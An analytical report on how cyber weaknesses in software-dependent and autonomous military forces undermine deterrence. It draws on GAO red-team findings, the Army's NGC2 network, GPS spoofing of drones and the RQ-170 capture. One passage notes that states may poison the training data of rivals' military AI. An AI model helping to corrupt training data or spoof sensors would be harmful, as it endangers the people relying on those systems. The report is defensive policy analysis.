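# How cyber vulnerabilities in autonomous and AI-enabled forces affect conventional and nuclear deterrence

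## How cyber weaknesses can weaken deterrence

Deterrence prevents an action, usually an armed attack, by making an opponent expect that the action would fail or bring it more harm than gain. The theory developed around nuclear weapons, and for decades strategists argued mostly about whether a government would dare to use them, and less about whether they would work. Modern forces run on software, use sensors to navigate and find targets, and receive orders over data links. An opponent can interfere with all of these before a war begins. If it succeeds, or merely believes it has, it may stop fearing those forces.

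### Denial, punishment and belief

Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by putting enough troops in the path of an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties, from economic sanctions to nuclear retaliation, that may extend far beyond the local fight. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2018) reports that most classic studies consider denial more reliable, because troops on the ground are visible, whereas an aggressor may convince itself that the defender won't carry out the punishment. In the formal model in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), denial mainly raises the probability of stopping the aggression, while punishment increases the aggressor's losses. A cyber attack can weaken either method, for example by blinding an air-defence battery needed for denial or preventing the launch of a missile needed for punishment.

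Strategists also distinguish conventional deterrence, which rests on non-nuclear forces, from strategic deterrence, which rests mainly on nuclear ones. Both need credibility, which is the opponent's belief that the deterring state has the ability and the will to carry out its threat. Mazarr stresses that deterrence depends on how strong the aggressor perceives the defender to be, whatever the defender's actual strength. A software flaw that nobody has discovered therefore leaves deterrence intact until fighting starts, while a flaw that the opponent only imagines can undermine it.

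Nuclear deterrence also requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (Freedman, 2021) describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed in the mid-1950s that a well-designed first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might prevent it from retaliating. Missile submarines eventually provided a second-strike capability. Secure second-strike capabilities support crisis stability, meaning that neither side has a reason to strike first during a crisis.

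Since the 1970s, planners have also worried about the command systems behind the weapons, because surviving missiles are of little use if no order reaches them. These nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems increasingly use digital technology. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) observes that opponents have reasons to penetrate them, for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce (attacks on an enemy's weapons and command systems) in wartime.

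### From doubtful will to doubtful ability

Most research on cyber deterrence is about how to deter cyberattacks. Mark Montgomery, then executive director of the congressionally created US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and Erica Borghard, then at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined how quiet intrusions in peacetime affect the deterrence of ordinary war. Their paper, *Cyber Threats and Vulnerabilities to Conventional and Strategic Deterrence* (2021), points out that the Cold War literature focused on resolve. A threat to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally was hard to believe because the consequences were out of proportion to any political aim. But credibility also depends on capability, which cyber operations can undermine. They may prevent weapons from working as intended, so that even a determined state cannot do what it threatens.

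Montgomery and Borghard add that cyber operations are secret, so the opponent may know of the damage while the deterring state does not. This makes doubts about a state's ability to carry out its threats harder to repair than doubts about its will. Mazarr lists several remedies for a government that suspects others doubt its resolve, including public commitments, defence treaties and troops stationed where an attack would hit them. But a government that does not know an intruder has compromised its weapons has no reason to act, and it keeps making threats that its opponent no longer believes.

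Montgomery and Borghard sort the weaknesses of American forces into four kinds. The most familiar lies inside a single weapon, whether still in development or already in service. They cite General David Goldfein, then head of the US Air Force, who described the F-35 fighter as "a computer that happens to fly". Commercial components add to the problem: in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was buying off-the-shelf technology with known security weaknesses. Until 2014 much of the Pentagon's cybersecurity work went into networks and office systems, with less for the weapons themselves. (Security tests of weapons in development then found serious flaws in nearly all of them, as the next section describes.)

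A network of weapons can be vulnerable even when each system in it seems secure. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, for example, links detection, command, targeting and firing, so an inspection of one part may miss a flaw that appears only when the parts interact. Old equipment adds to the problem because an intruder can enter through a poorly protected legacy system and move to a newer one connected to it. When Montgomery and Borghard wrote, the Pentagon had no systematic way to map these dependencies, so it could not reliably predict how far the effects of an intrusion would spread.

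An opponent can target a system through its supply chain before it is finished. Insecure hardware or software from any supplier can compromise the finished product. Responsibility for supply-chain security was spread across many offices inside and outside the Pentagon. Adding security requirements late in a programme also costs more and works less well than including them in the design.

An opponent could manipulate commanders without exploiting a flaw in any machine. It could feed them false information to make them use a weapon by mistake, or to make them distrust a lawful order and refuse it. Montgomery and Borghard worry about this most in nuclear command, and they found that existing Pentagon policies on weapon vulnerabilities did not address it at all.

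These sources give strong evidence that weaknesses exist but little evidence of how the weaknesses affect opponents. They name no aggressor that was emboldened by access to American weapons, and such a case would be hard to document. An attacker who gets into a system may also still be unable to disable it at a chosen time. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, take the danger to nuclear command seriously but say that a real attacker faces formidable problems of intelligence, planning and control in turning a technical possibility into a usable weapon. Local military strength is also only part of deterrence. Mazarr notes that the Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any time in the Cold War but held back because of the larger ramifications. One faulty weapon would not have changed that calculation much.

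### What autonomy adds

Montgomery and Borghard count automation, along with connectivity, precision and detailed awareness of the battlefield, among the strengths that also give attackers points of entry. The risk is greater in an autonomous system, a machine that selects some of its own actions without further human input once activated, because a software fault can affect its choice of action. When a fault disables a tool in a crewed aircraft, the pilot may notice and improvise, and can look out of the window if an instrument gives an absurd reading. An autonomous system relies on its sensors alone and cannot tell a false signal from a true one unless its designers gave it some way to cross-check them.

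A remotely piloted drone needs a constant radio connection, so an enemy can defeat it by jamming, or drowning out, the signal. An autonomous drone can continue without that connection, but it relies more on its software and sensors. It still needs a connection at some point to receive its mission, updates or an order to return.

Attackers can also target the data used to train machine-learning software. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that failures known from civilian AI, such as data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) and badly assembled training sets, may also occur in war, with lethal effects. Armed forces have an incentive to corrupt the data their rivals collect. Hardly any real data exists on nuclear crises, so developers may have to generate it from simulations and wargames, which introduces other errors.

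Identical machines can also fail together. Suppose a state has 100 drones, and each works nine times in ten, with independent faults. About 90 will fly, and the chance that fewer than 80 do is well below one in a hundred. Now suppose the drones are otherwise perfectly reliable but share a flaw that would let an enemy ground them all, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has found it. The average is still 90, but one time in ten, none of them will fly. A planner who looks only at average reliability will miss this risk, while an enemy who has found the flaw will know that it can ground the whole force.

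### The arithmetic of a hidden weakness

A small model shows when such knowledge matters. A challenger is considering an attack. It gains B if the defending force fails and pays C if the force works, and it puts the chance that the force works at p. If the challenger does nothing, it gains and loses nothing. The expected result of attacking is (1 − p)B − pC, which is positive when

p < B/(B + C).

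With B = 100 and C = 150, the threshold for deterrence is 100/250, or 0.4. The defender feels safe because it believes its force will work with probability 0.9, more than twice the threshold. But the challenger has hidden access to the defender's systems and knows that this access lowers the probability to 0.3, so it attacks. The attack surprises the defender, which could not have predicted it from its own figures.

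A challenger that is only 50% confident in its access averages the two cases, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, so it does not attack. The table shows the expected result of attacking for these three challengers, first with the conventional cost and then with a nuclear cost of 9,900.

| What the challenger knows | p | Result if C = 150 | Result if C = 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no access | 0.9 | −125 | −8,900 |
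| It is half sure of its access | 0.6 | −50 | −5,900 |
| It is certain of its access | 0.3 | +25 | −2,900 |

In the conventional case, the challenger must be more than five-sixths sure of its access before an attack is worthwhile, so doubt protects the defender. Frequent changes to software and equipment help deterrence if they leave an intruder unsure whether its foothold still works, even if they never expose the intruder. Punishment can also make up for a failure of denial. Raising C from 150 to 400 lowers the threshold to 0.2, and even a challenger certain of its access then does better not to attack.

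With C = 9,900, the threshold is 100/10,000, or 0.01, so a defending force with a 70 percent chance of failing can still deter. Hidden access would have to disable retaliation more than 99 times in 100 to undermine deterrence. Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, reached much the same result at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with a fuller model. It starts from the game of chicken, in which two states each stand firm or back down and the worst outcome follows if both stand firm, and gives each state some probability of disabling the other's launch by cyber attack. That probability changes the character of the game only above a threshold, which depends on the extra gain from winning the standoff relative to the loss avoided by backing down. With a gain of 100 and an avoided loss of 9,900, the threshold is 0.99. Soper concluded that in nuclear standoffs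 the access would have to be extremely robust to have any effect.

In Soper's game, if one state passes the threshold, it stands firm and the other submits, because both know the probabilities. A state that does not know its missiles will fail has no reason to submit, which is the situation that worries Montgomery and Borghard. Soper also sketches a version in which the players do not know each other's cyber abilities. In that version, a state may not know which game it is playing.

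The figure of 0.01 is less reassuring than it looks, because p is the chance that the defender's leaders order the response multiplied by the chance that the weapons then work. For a nuclear attack on the defender's own cities, the first chance may be close to 1. For an attack on a distant ally, a challenger might put it at one in twenty. Hidden access would then only have to reduce the chance that the weapons work to below one in five to bring p under 0.01. Cyber access could therefore weaken nuclear promises to allies even if it left a substantial chance that the weapons would work.

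### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the model, peace is worth zero to the challenger, but governments sometimes see peace as a slow defeat. Mazarr's recurring example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders believed the country faced ruin unless it acted and persuaded themselves that they could win. If doing nothing is instead worth -75 to the challenger, the threshold in the conventional case rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the half-sure challenger, at 0.6, attacks. A desperate state therefore needs much less confidence in its hackers to attack than a contented one does. For the same reason, Mazarr recommends combining threats with reassurance, which makes peace more bearable for the other side.

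Leaders also don't estimate p calmly. Trinkunas and Lin argue that new military technologies leave less time for decisions, and that people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts. Some become overconfident, and an overconfident challenger will overestimate its access and set p too low. Fear can make a leader cautious if they think about the consequences, or lead them to strike first if they expect to be attacked anyway.

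States face each other for decades, and a challenger that uses its cyber access now may lose it once the victim finds and repairs the flaw, so it has a reason to save that access for a war that matters. (Secrecy also makes access nearly useless for bargaining, as the section on North Korean missiles discusses.) A state's behavior in earlier crises may matter less than Cold War leaders assumed. According to Mazarr, recent research has mostly discredited the idea that a state has a single reputation for toughness, though its recent dealings with an opponent can still affect that opponent's estimate of the risk.

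The model also omits the challenger's own forces, which run on software too. Cyber weaknesses in those forces can strengthen deterrence. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that cyber attacks on sensors might make offensive operations harder and so make war less likely. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a state could mislead the AI-assisted surveillance used to find its mobile nuclear missiles, enough to make an attacker doubt that a first strike would succeed.

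### Three routes to failure

Deterrence can fail because *the opponent correctly expects the force to fail*, as in the surprise attack of the worked example. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the nuclear form, in which the victim keeps trying to deter with a nuclear force that it does not realise is degraded or gone. The two sides enter the crisis with different estimates of the balance of power, and in the theory of war that they use, such differences are a main cause of fighting. The victim refuses a compromise that it would have accepted had it known its true position.

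Deterrence can also fail because *the opponent wrongly expects the force to fail*. If the challenger puts p at 0.3 when the real figure is 0.9, it starts a war with an expected loss of 125 by its own valuation of the outcomes. Such mistakes are easy to make. Montgomery and Borghard note that the effects of cyber operations are hard to predict and hard to measure afterwards, and that an attacker may not be able to keep a target at risk for long. A software update can end an intruder's access without the intruder noticing. Better security does not fully protect the defender in this case, because its weapons already worked. The defender would have to convince the challenger that they work, preferably without revealing how.

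Finally, *the owner may lose confidence in its own force*. The inequality leaves this out because it includes only the challenger's choice. The owner may lose confidence even if the opponent has not touched the force. Montgomery and Borghard quote the strategist Austin Long's warning that attacks on civilian systems such as power supplies could stoke fears of intruders in military networks. It is uncertain how a frightened owner would respond. Gartzke and Lindsay cite the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who fears that a nuclear state facing sudden holes in its warning systems might strike first instead of waiting to retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay think it equally plausible that the state would conclude it is weaker than it had thought and compromise.

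Some reactions begin well before any crisis. Trinkunas and Lin expect that states which doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack may plan to launch on warning, before the first warhead lands, or may give field commanders advance authority to fire in case they lose contact with the capital. Either step makes retaliation more certain but leaves less time, or fewer people, to discover that the warning was false.

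## Security tests of American weapons and command software

In the worked example, the defender did not know about an intruder, so it put the chance that its force would work at 0.9. Governments base such estimates partly on tests. From 2012 to 2017, American military testers looked for security flaws in weapons under development, and in nearly every major programme they found flaws that could stop a mission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compiled the results in October 2018.

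### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The testers worked as red teams, attacking each system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a two-person team that got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system while the operators were using it. One team sent users a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Security varied, and one weapon kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

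The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers, from nascent to advanced, and the test teams rarely needed methods above the third. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found commercial software still running with its default password. A test official told GAO that speed is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy can spend months on a break-in. The strongest states can do that, but a weapon vulnerable to simple methods is exposed to many more opponents.

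Operators often missed the intruders. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy". One intrusion detector correctly flagged the test team, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. Activity logs recorded several of the intrusions, but nobody read them. Operators did not always respond effectively even when told of an intrusion. In one test they tried to block the team, which easily got around them, and in another they needed outside help to restore the weapon.

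The failure to detect intrusions matters more for deterrence than the intrusions themselves. Montgomery and Borghard worried about damage that the opponent knows about and the owner does not, and these tests show how easily that can happen. Frequent crashes make detection harder, because a crew used to faulty software cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault and could mistake either for the other in a crisis.

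Some flaws remained unfixed after testers had found them. One team tested a weapon in which earlier testers had found 20 vulnerabilities. Developers had corrected only one, and the team used the old flaws to take control. The programme's officials said that they had a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to apply it. Even diligent offices have trouble patching quickly, because an untested patch in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months.

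### Why programme officials discounted the results

Many officials GAO interviewed believed that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never undergone a security test. They cited the security controls they had installed, but red teams routinely defeated controls that developers had set up badly. One system limited what each user could open but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

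Some officials whose weapons had been tested questioned the tests' realism. They argued that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would, and had asked the programme office for design details. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy does not face a tester's limits on time and money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, so the extra information and access made up for part of the difference.

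The testers are right if the purpose is to find flaws, but the officials have a point about probability. A test that begins with inside knowledge shows what a well-informed enemy could do, not how likely any enemy is to be that well informed. In the earlier model, such a test helps estimate p only for a challenger that has access.

GAO did not name the weapons, and the nine programme offices it interviewed were not a representative sample. The weapons were still in development, so their makers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons reached troops. But the tests also understated the danger in some ways, because teams generally left out industrial control systems, which run equipment such as ships' engines, and one team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that a weapon relied on. GAO presented no evidence that a foreign state had entered any of these weapons. Even after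 a red team shows that a way in exists, an enemy would still have to develop a usable cyberattack from it.

### Orders from Congress and later tests

Before the study appeared, Congress had used the annual defence authorization act for 2016 to require the Secretary of Defense to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019 and to develop ways of reducing the risks. It added further assessment requirements in the acts for 2018, 2020 and 2021. The first evaluations focused on weapons already in service. As of 2018, the Pentagon had no permanent process for rechecking them as their software aged.

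The Pentagon also issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides on weapons cybersecurity from 2014 to 2018, and in 2015 it began requiring new weapons to keep their critical functions during a cyberattack. Because such rules apply mainly to new programmes, GAO warned that many years might pass before weapons designed under them reached troops.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of weapons in realistic combat conditions and reports to Congress every year. Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, reports that red teams found Pentagon networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018, but that DOT&E estimated the defenders were not improving faster than their potential attackers. DOT&E conducted 49 cyber assessments in fiscal 2022, but according to its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*,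 shortages of staff and resources limited how well red teams could imitate a hostile state. In its fiscal 2023 assessments, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. This matters for drones in particular, because a drone that never connects to the internet may still have a radio receiver.

DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), assessed whether 12 systems would survive enemy action, which includes physical and electronic attack as well as cyberattack. Six would, two would in part and four would not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had passed, but with just 12 systems in the latest group, the difference could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight.

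Gaps in testing also make progress hard to measure. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations for fiscal 2025, DOT&E lacked the data to reach at least one of its main conclusions, and some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers. The office could not determine whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyberattack.

### Cuts to the test office

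On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop work that was redundant or not required by law and to reduce its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, released on June 30, 2026, gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after the order.

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land and space warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
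| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team got most of its positions back, but the four warfare groups, which follow particular aircraft, ships, vehicles and satellites, recovered fewer than half of theirs. The lost positions also affect cybersecurity because, although a network intrusion specialist may find a way into a radar, someone who knows the radar can better judge what the intrusion would do to a battle.

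Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made classified work harder. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because it merged some entries on its list.

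GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence of harm comes largely from the staff who absorbed the extra work. It did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the larger office would have caught, though it may be too early for such a case to appear. The cuts make the Pentagon less likely to find vulnerabilities that an intruder already knows about, but they do not make any weapon easier to attack.

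### The Army's new command network

The Army was meanwhile developing a battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), at unusual speed. NGC2 combines information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles in one software system, with applications for planning, tracking forces and operating drones. In July 2025 the Army awarded a $100 million prototype contract to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. Its partners included Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

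On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote a memo calling for the system to be treated as "very high risk". The memo reached the press about a month later. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's complaint about an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

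*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or task. The system kept no log of what users did, and it ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that reviewers still had to examine. Chiulli based the "very high risk" rating on the likelihood that an enemy would gain "persistent undetectable access".

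These flaws made each other worse, because an intruder with a single stolen account might have been able to read everything, and without logs nobody could have reconstructed what the intruder took. Operators in the tests that GAO reviewed had logs but failed to read them, whereas the NGC2 prototype had no logs. The unrestricted access also violated zero trust, a security design that assumes intruders are already inside and checks every user, device and request.

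Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had turned up in its own platform, which does not address Chiulli's criticism of the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and he believed only one application still had vulnerabilities. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Army officials said the fixes allowed a September exercise to go ahead without delay.

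These replies are plausible, because security reviews exist to find such flaws and the Army found these in a prototype within two months of the contract. But the replies come from the organisations that built and bought the system, and missing access controls are a more basic fault than a few errors in code.

The programme has since grown quickly. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the part of NGC2 that all units will share, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that the work is part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. In July, about 10,000 soldiers joined a ten-day exercise in the California desert, held mainly to test NGC2.

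Army officials describe much stricter security in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), which reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. The Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences over the past year. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

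That is a clear improvement on alarms that operators ignored. But it may create a weakness, because an enemy that could make a healthy application look suspicious might get it shut off during a battle. Neither Axios nor DefenseScoop reports how often Cyber Command's assessors tried to break in or how often they succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much safer the network has become.

The exercise also exposed ordinary faults. Some hardware overheated, and soldiers fairly often lost their connections. Some units kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Such backups also help against cyberattacks, because an intruder gains less by disabling a network that the unit can fight without.

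### Fast fielding and tested security

After the exercise, the Army declared NGC2 ready for wider use and planned to equip the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, later in 2026. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that moving too slowly endangers the country more than moving too fast. He has a case, because major weapons take an average of over 12 years to deliver, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and that gives an opponent a long time to study them. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command office, defended releasing an imperfect system and improving it in stages. Frequent updates can also end an intruder's access.

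The earlier model, in which the challenger attacks a conventional force if p is below 0.4, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that an existing force works with probability 0.6. A new network raises this to 0.8, unless the enemy is inside it, in which case the figure drops to 0.3. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy is inside, the average is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The old force would always have deterred this challenger. The new network, although it looks like a clear improvement, fails to deter it one time in ten, when the challenger knows that it is inside. If the old force had instead worked with probability 0.35, it would never have deterred the challenger, and the new network would raise the rate of deterrence from zero to nine times in ten.

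Driscoll's argument therefore depends on how weak the Army's present command systems are and how likely an enemy is to break into the new one. AI models that find software flaws, which a later section covers, could raise or lower that likelihood. An exercise in which nobody has broken into the network measures only the 0.8.

The Army may not have to choose between speed and testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that weapon programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, when the tests frequently only reveal that the original plans were unrealistic. Leading companies involve testers from the start and test each version as they build it, but Pentagon policies for the most expensive weapons largely did not require this. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to modernise its test facilities and streamline testing, but also to reduce test oversight. Early and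 repeated testing needs skilled testers, and DOT&E had just lost about half of its civilian positions.

### Whether publishing flaws weakens deterrence

If deterrence depends on what opponents believe, a government has some reason to hide evidence that its weapons can fail. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said would strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the removal appeared to break laws requiring that an unclassified report be produced each year and posted online. The files were still on the website on August 17, and anyone who knew the address could open them.

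Publishing test findings could help an attacker break in or lower an opponent's opinion of American forces. The 2018 study gave attackers little help, since GAO left out the names of weapons and the Pentagon reviewed the text before release. It probably had little effect on opponents' opinions either. In the model, a challenger that puts p at 0.9 would attack only if its estimate fell below 0.4, and a general finding about unnamed weapons in development is little reason for such a large change. A state with poor intelligence might take such reports more seriously, but it would also be less able to exploit the flaws.

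The NGC2 memo is a harder case because it named the system and listed its missing controls. An enemy that learned the system kept no logs would know it could act without leaving a record. The harm was limited because the system was a prototype and, according to the Army, developers had fixed most of the flaws by the time the press reported them. Publishing the same list during a war, while soldiers relied on the unrepaired network, would have been reckless.

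Secrecy also keeps information about vulnerabilities from people who need it. The Pentagon usually classifies vulnerabilities in weapons in service as top secret or higher. In 2018 GAO found that the officials who assessed weapons could not tell other programmes about the specific flaws they found, and experts said that designers could unknowingly repeat a flaw. Some operators lacked the clearance to learn about threats to their own systems, and some Navy ships had nowhere to store the information. Officials running one heavily connected weapon said that it was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification kept them from learning about vulnerabilities in the systems it connected to.

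## Drones that can be jammed, misled or captured

Most drones depend on radio signals that an enemy can interfere with from a distance, so it can stop or mislead a drone without breaking into any computer. Both armies in Ukraine do this routinely. Soldiers who lose their command network can switch to a whiteboard, but a drone has only the backups its designers built into it.

### What a drone needs from outside

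A typical uncrewed aircraft receives orders over a control link, sends video to its operator, and finds its position from satellites, usually those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Its owner updates its software between flights. An enemy can jam the radio signals or spoof them, which means replacing a true signal with a false one.

When a drone loses its control link, its next move depends on its programming. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that some Russian drones fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. One Ukrainian unit switches its jammer on and off to keep a drone that turns back flying to and fro until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also imitated the enemy operator and sent a command to reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real operator, failed to reconnect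 and fell to the ground.

A drone that loses its position signal can keep navigating for a while with inertial sensors, which track its movements, but small errors add up and it drifts off course. A false position signal is harder to notice than a lost one because the drone flies normally but towards the wrong place.

Without video, an operator can still send orders but cannot see the target. An enemy may instead leave the video running and watch it, which does not change the drone's behaviour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports that in 2009 militants in Iraq used off-the-shelf software to download live, unencrypted video from American Predator drones.

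A drone that misses a software update flies as before until it meets a new kind of jamming that the update would have helped it resist. A false update could alter anything the software controls, and the owner might notice nothing unusual until the drone failed in combat.

### The capture of the RQ-170

On November 29, 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone on a secret mission for the CIA. Iran announced on December 4 that it had brought the aircraft down, and a few days later showed it nearly intact on television.

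Iran's account comes mainly from an anonymous engineer who told The Christian Science Monitor that he was working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists jammed its communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. The drone landed at Kashmar, 140 miles inside Iran, while its navigation system showed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The two sites had almost the same altitude, but the engineer said a difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside, which Iran hid behind banners when it displayed the aircraft. He said his colleagues had developed the method by studying simpler American drones that Iran had captured or shot down.

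American officials blamed a malfunction. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby, quoted by ABC News, saw no indication of "hostile activity of any kind". The CIA then spent ten weeks investigating. According to Fox News, investigators thought one of the drone's three main data streams had sent bad information to its operator, who may have landed it by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review ruled out Iranian jamming. But the investigators could not reproduce the malfunction and did not have the aircraft.

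According to Dawn (2011), officials also argued that the drone was programmed to return to base if it merely lost its link. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011), the robotics expert Peter Singer said instead that it would circle or land. If Singer was right, the drone could have come down intact in Iran without any spoofing, whether Iran had jammed the link or a part had failed.

Outside experts had other doubts about Iran's account. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Iran would have had to find a stealth drone at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam an encrypted GPS signal and then supply a false one that the drone's software would accept. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought this possible only with Russian or Chinese help. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, argued that a state with such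 an ability would not want to reveal it.

Raduege's argument is not conclusive, because a state may gain more by frightening an opponent than by keeping a technique secret. But the claim had little visible effect here. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said the drone flights over Iran would "absolutely" continue.

Neither government has proved its account. Iran may well have jammed the link, but spoofing the landing would have required much more skill, and the only detailed evidence for it is an anonymous interview. American officials said they had no evidence of hacking, but Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) noted that it was unclear how they would know. The CIA had ten weeks to find the cause and could not reproduce it. In a war, commanders might have only hours to decide whether one lost drone meant that the rest of the fleet was unsafe to fly.

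### What spoofing tests established

On June 19, 2012, researchers from the University of Texas took over a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the aircraft as unmodified, about five feet long and of a type that police forces used. While it hovered, the team transmitted counterfeit GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. Todd Humphreys, who led the team's laboratory, testified that a safety pilot took control when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2013).

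The drone also carried an altimeter, and its software ignored the altitude that GPS reported. But the software still used GPS vertical speed to help estimate height, which was enough to bring the aircraft down. An extra sensor therefore protects a drone only if the software compares the readings and has a sound rule for choosing between them. Humphreys made a similar point about crewed aircraft, whose better inertial sensors help against spoofing only if the navigation system checks the GPS data for suspicious movements.

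The tests proved that an attacker could take short-term control of a drone that relied on civilian GPS, which is unencrypted. They did not show that Iran could do the same to the RQ-170, which should have used encrypted military signals. Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable", but mentioned other experts' suggestion that Iran could have jammed the military signals and counterfeited the civilian ones if the RQ-170 was designed to fall back on civilian GPS. Nobody has shown publicly that the drone had this fallback.

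Steering a drone precisely is difficult, even with civilian signals. Humphreys told Congress that it requires tracking the drone's location to within a few metres, which is especially hard if the drone has a stealth design. Making a drone crash takes much less skill and matters more for deterrence by denial, because an invader only has to make enough of the defender's drones miss, not capture them.

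### Jamming and satellite links in Ukraine

The Air Force apparently knew of the danger before it lost the RQ-170. News Tribune quotes what appears to be an April 2011 study by the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which called communications links a "primary target of the adversary".

In Ukraine, jamming protects an area even when it brings down no drones. Laichter and Moroziuk describe maps showing that Russian drones began to avoid an area after a Ukrainian unit set up a jamming system there. Such detours reduce the drones' effective range. But the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary." Ukrainian crews have to identify unfamiliar signals, experiment with countermeasures and share what works with other units.

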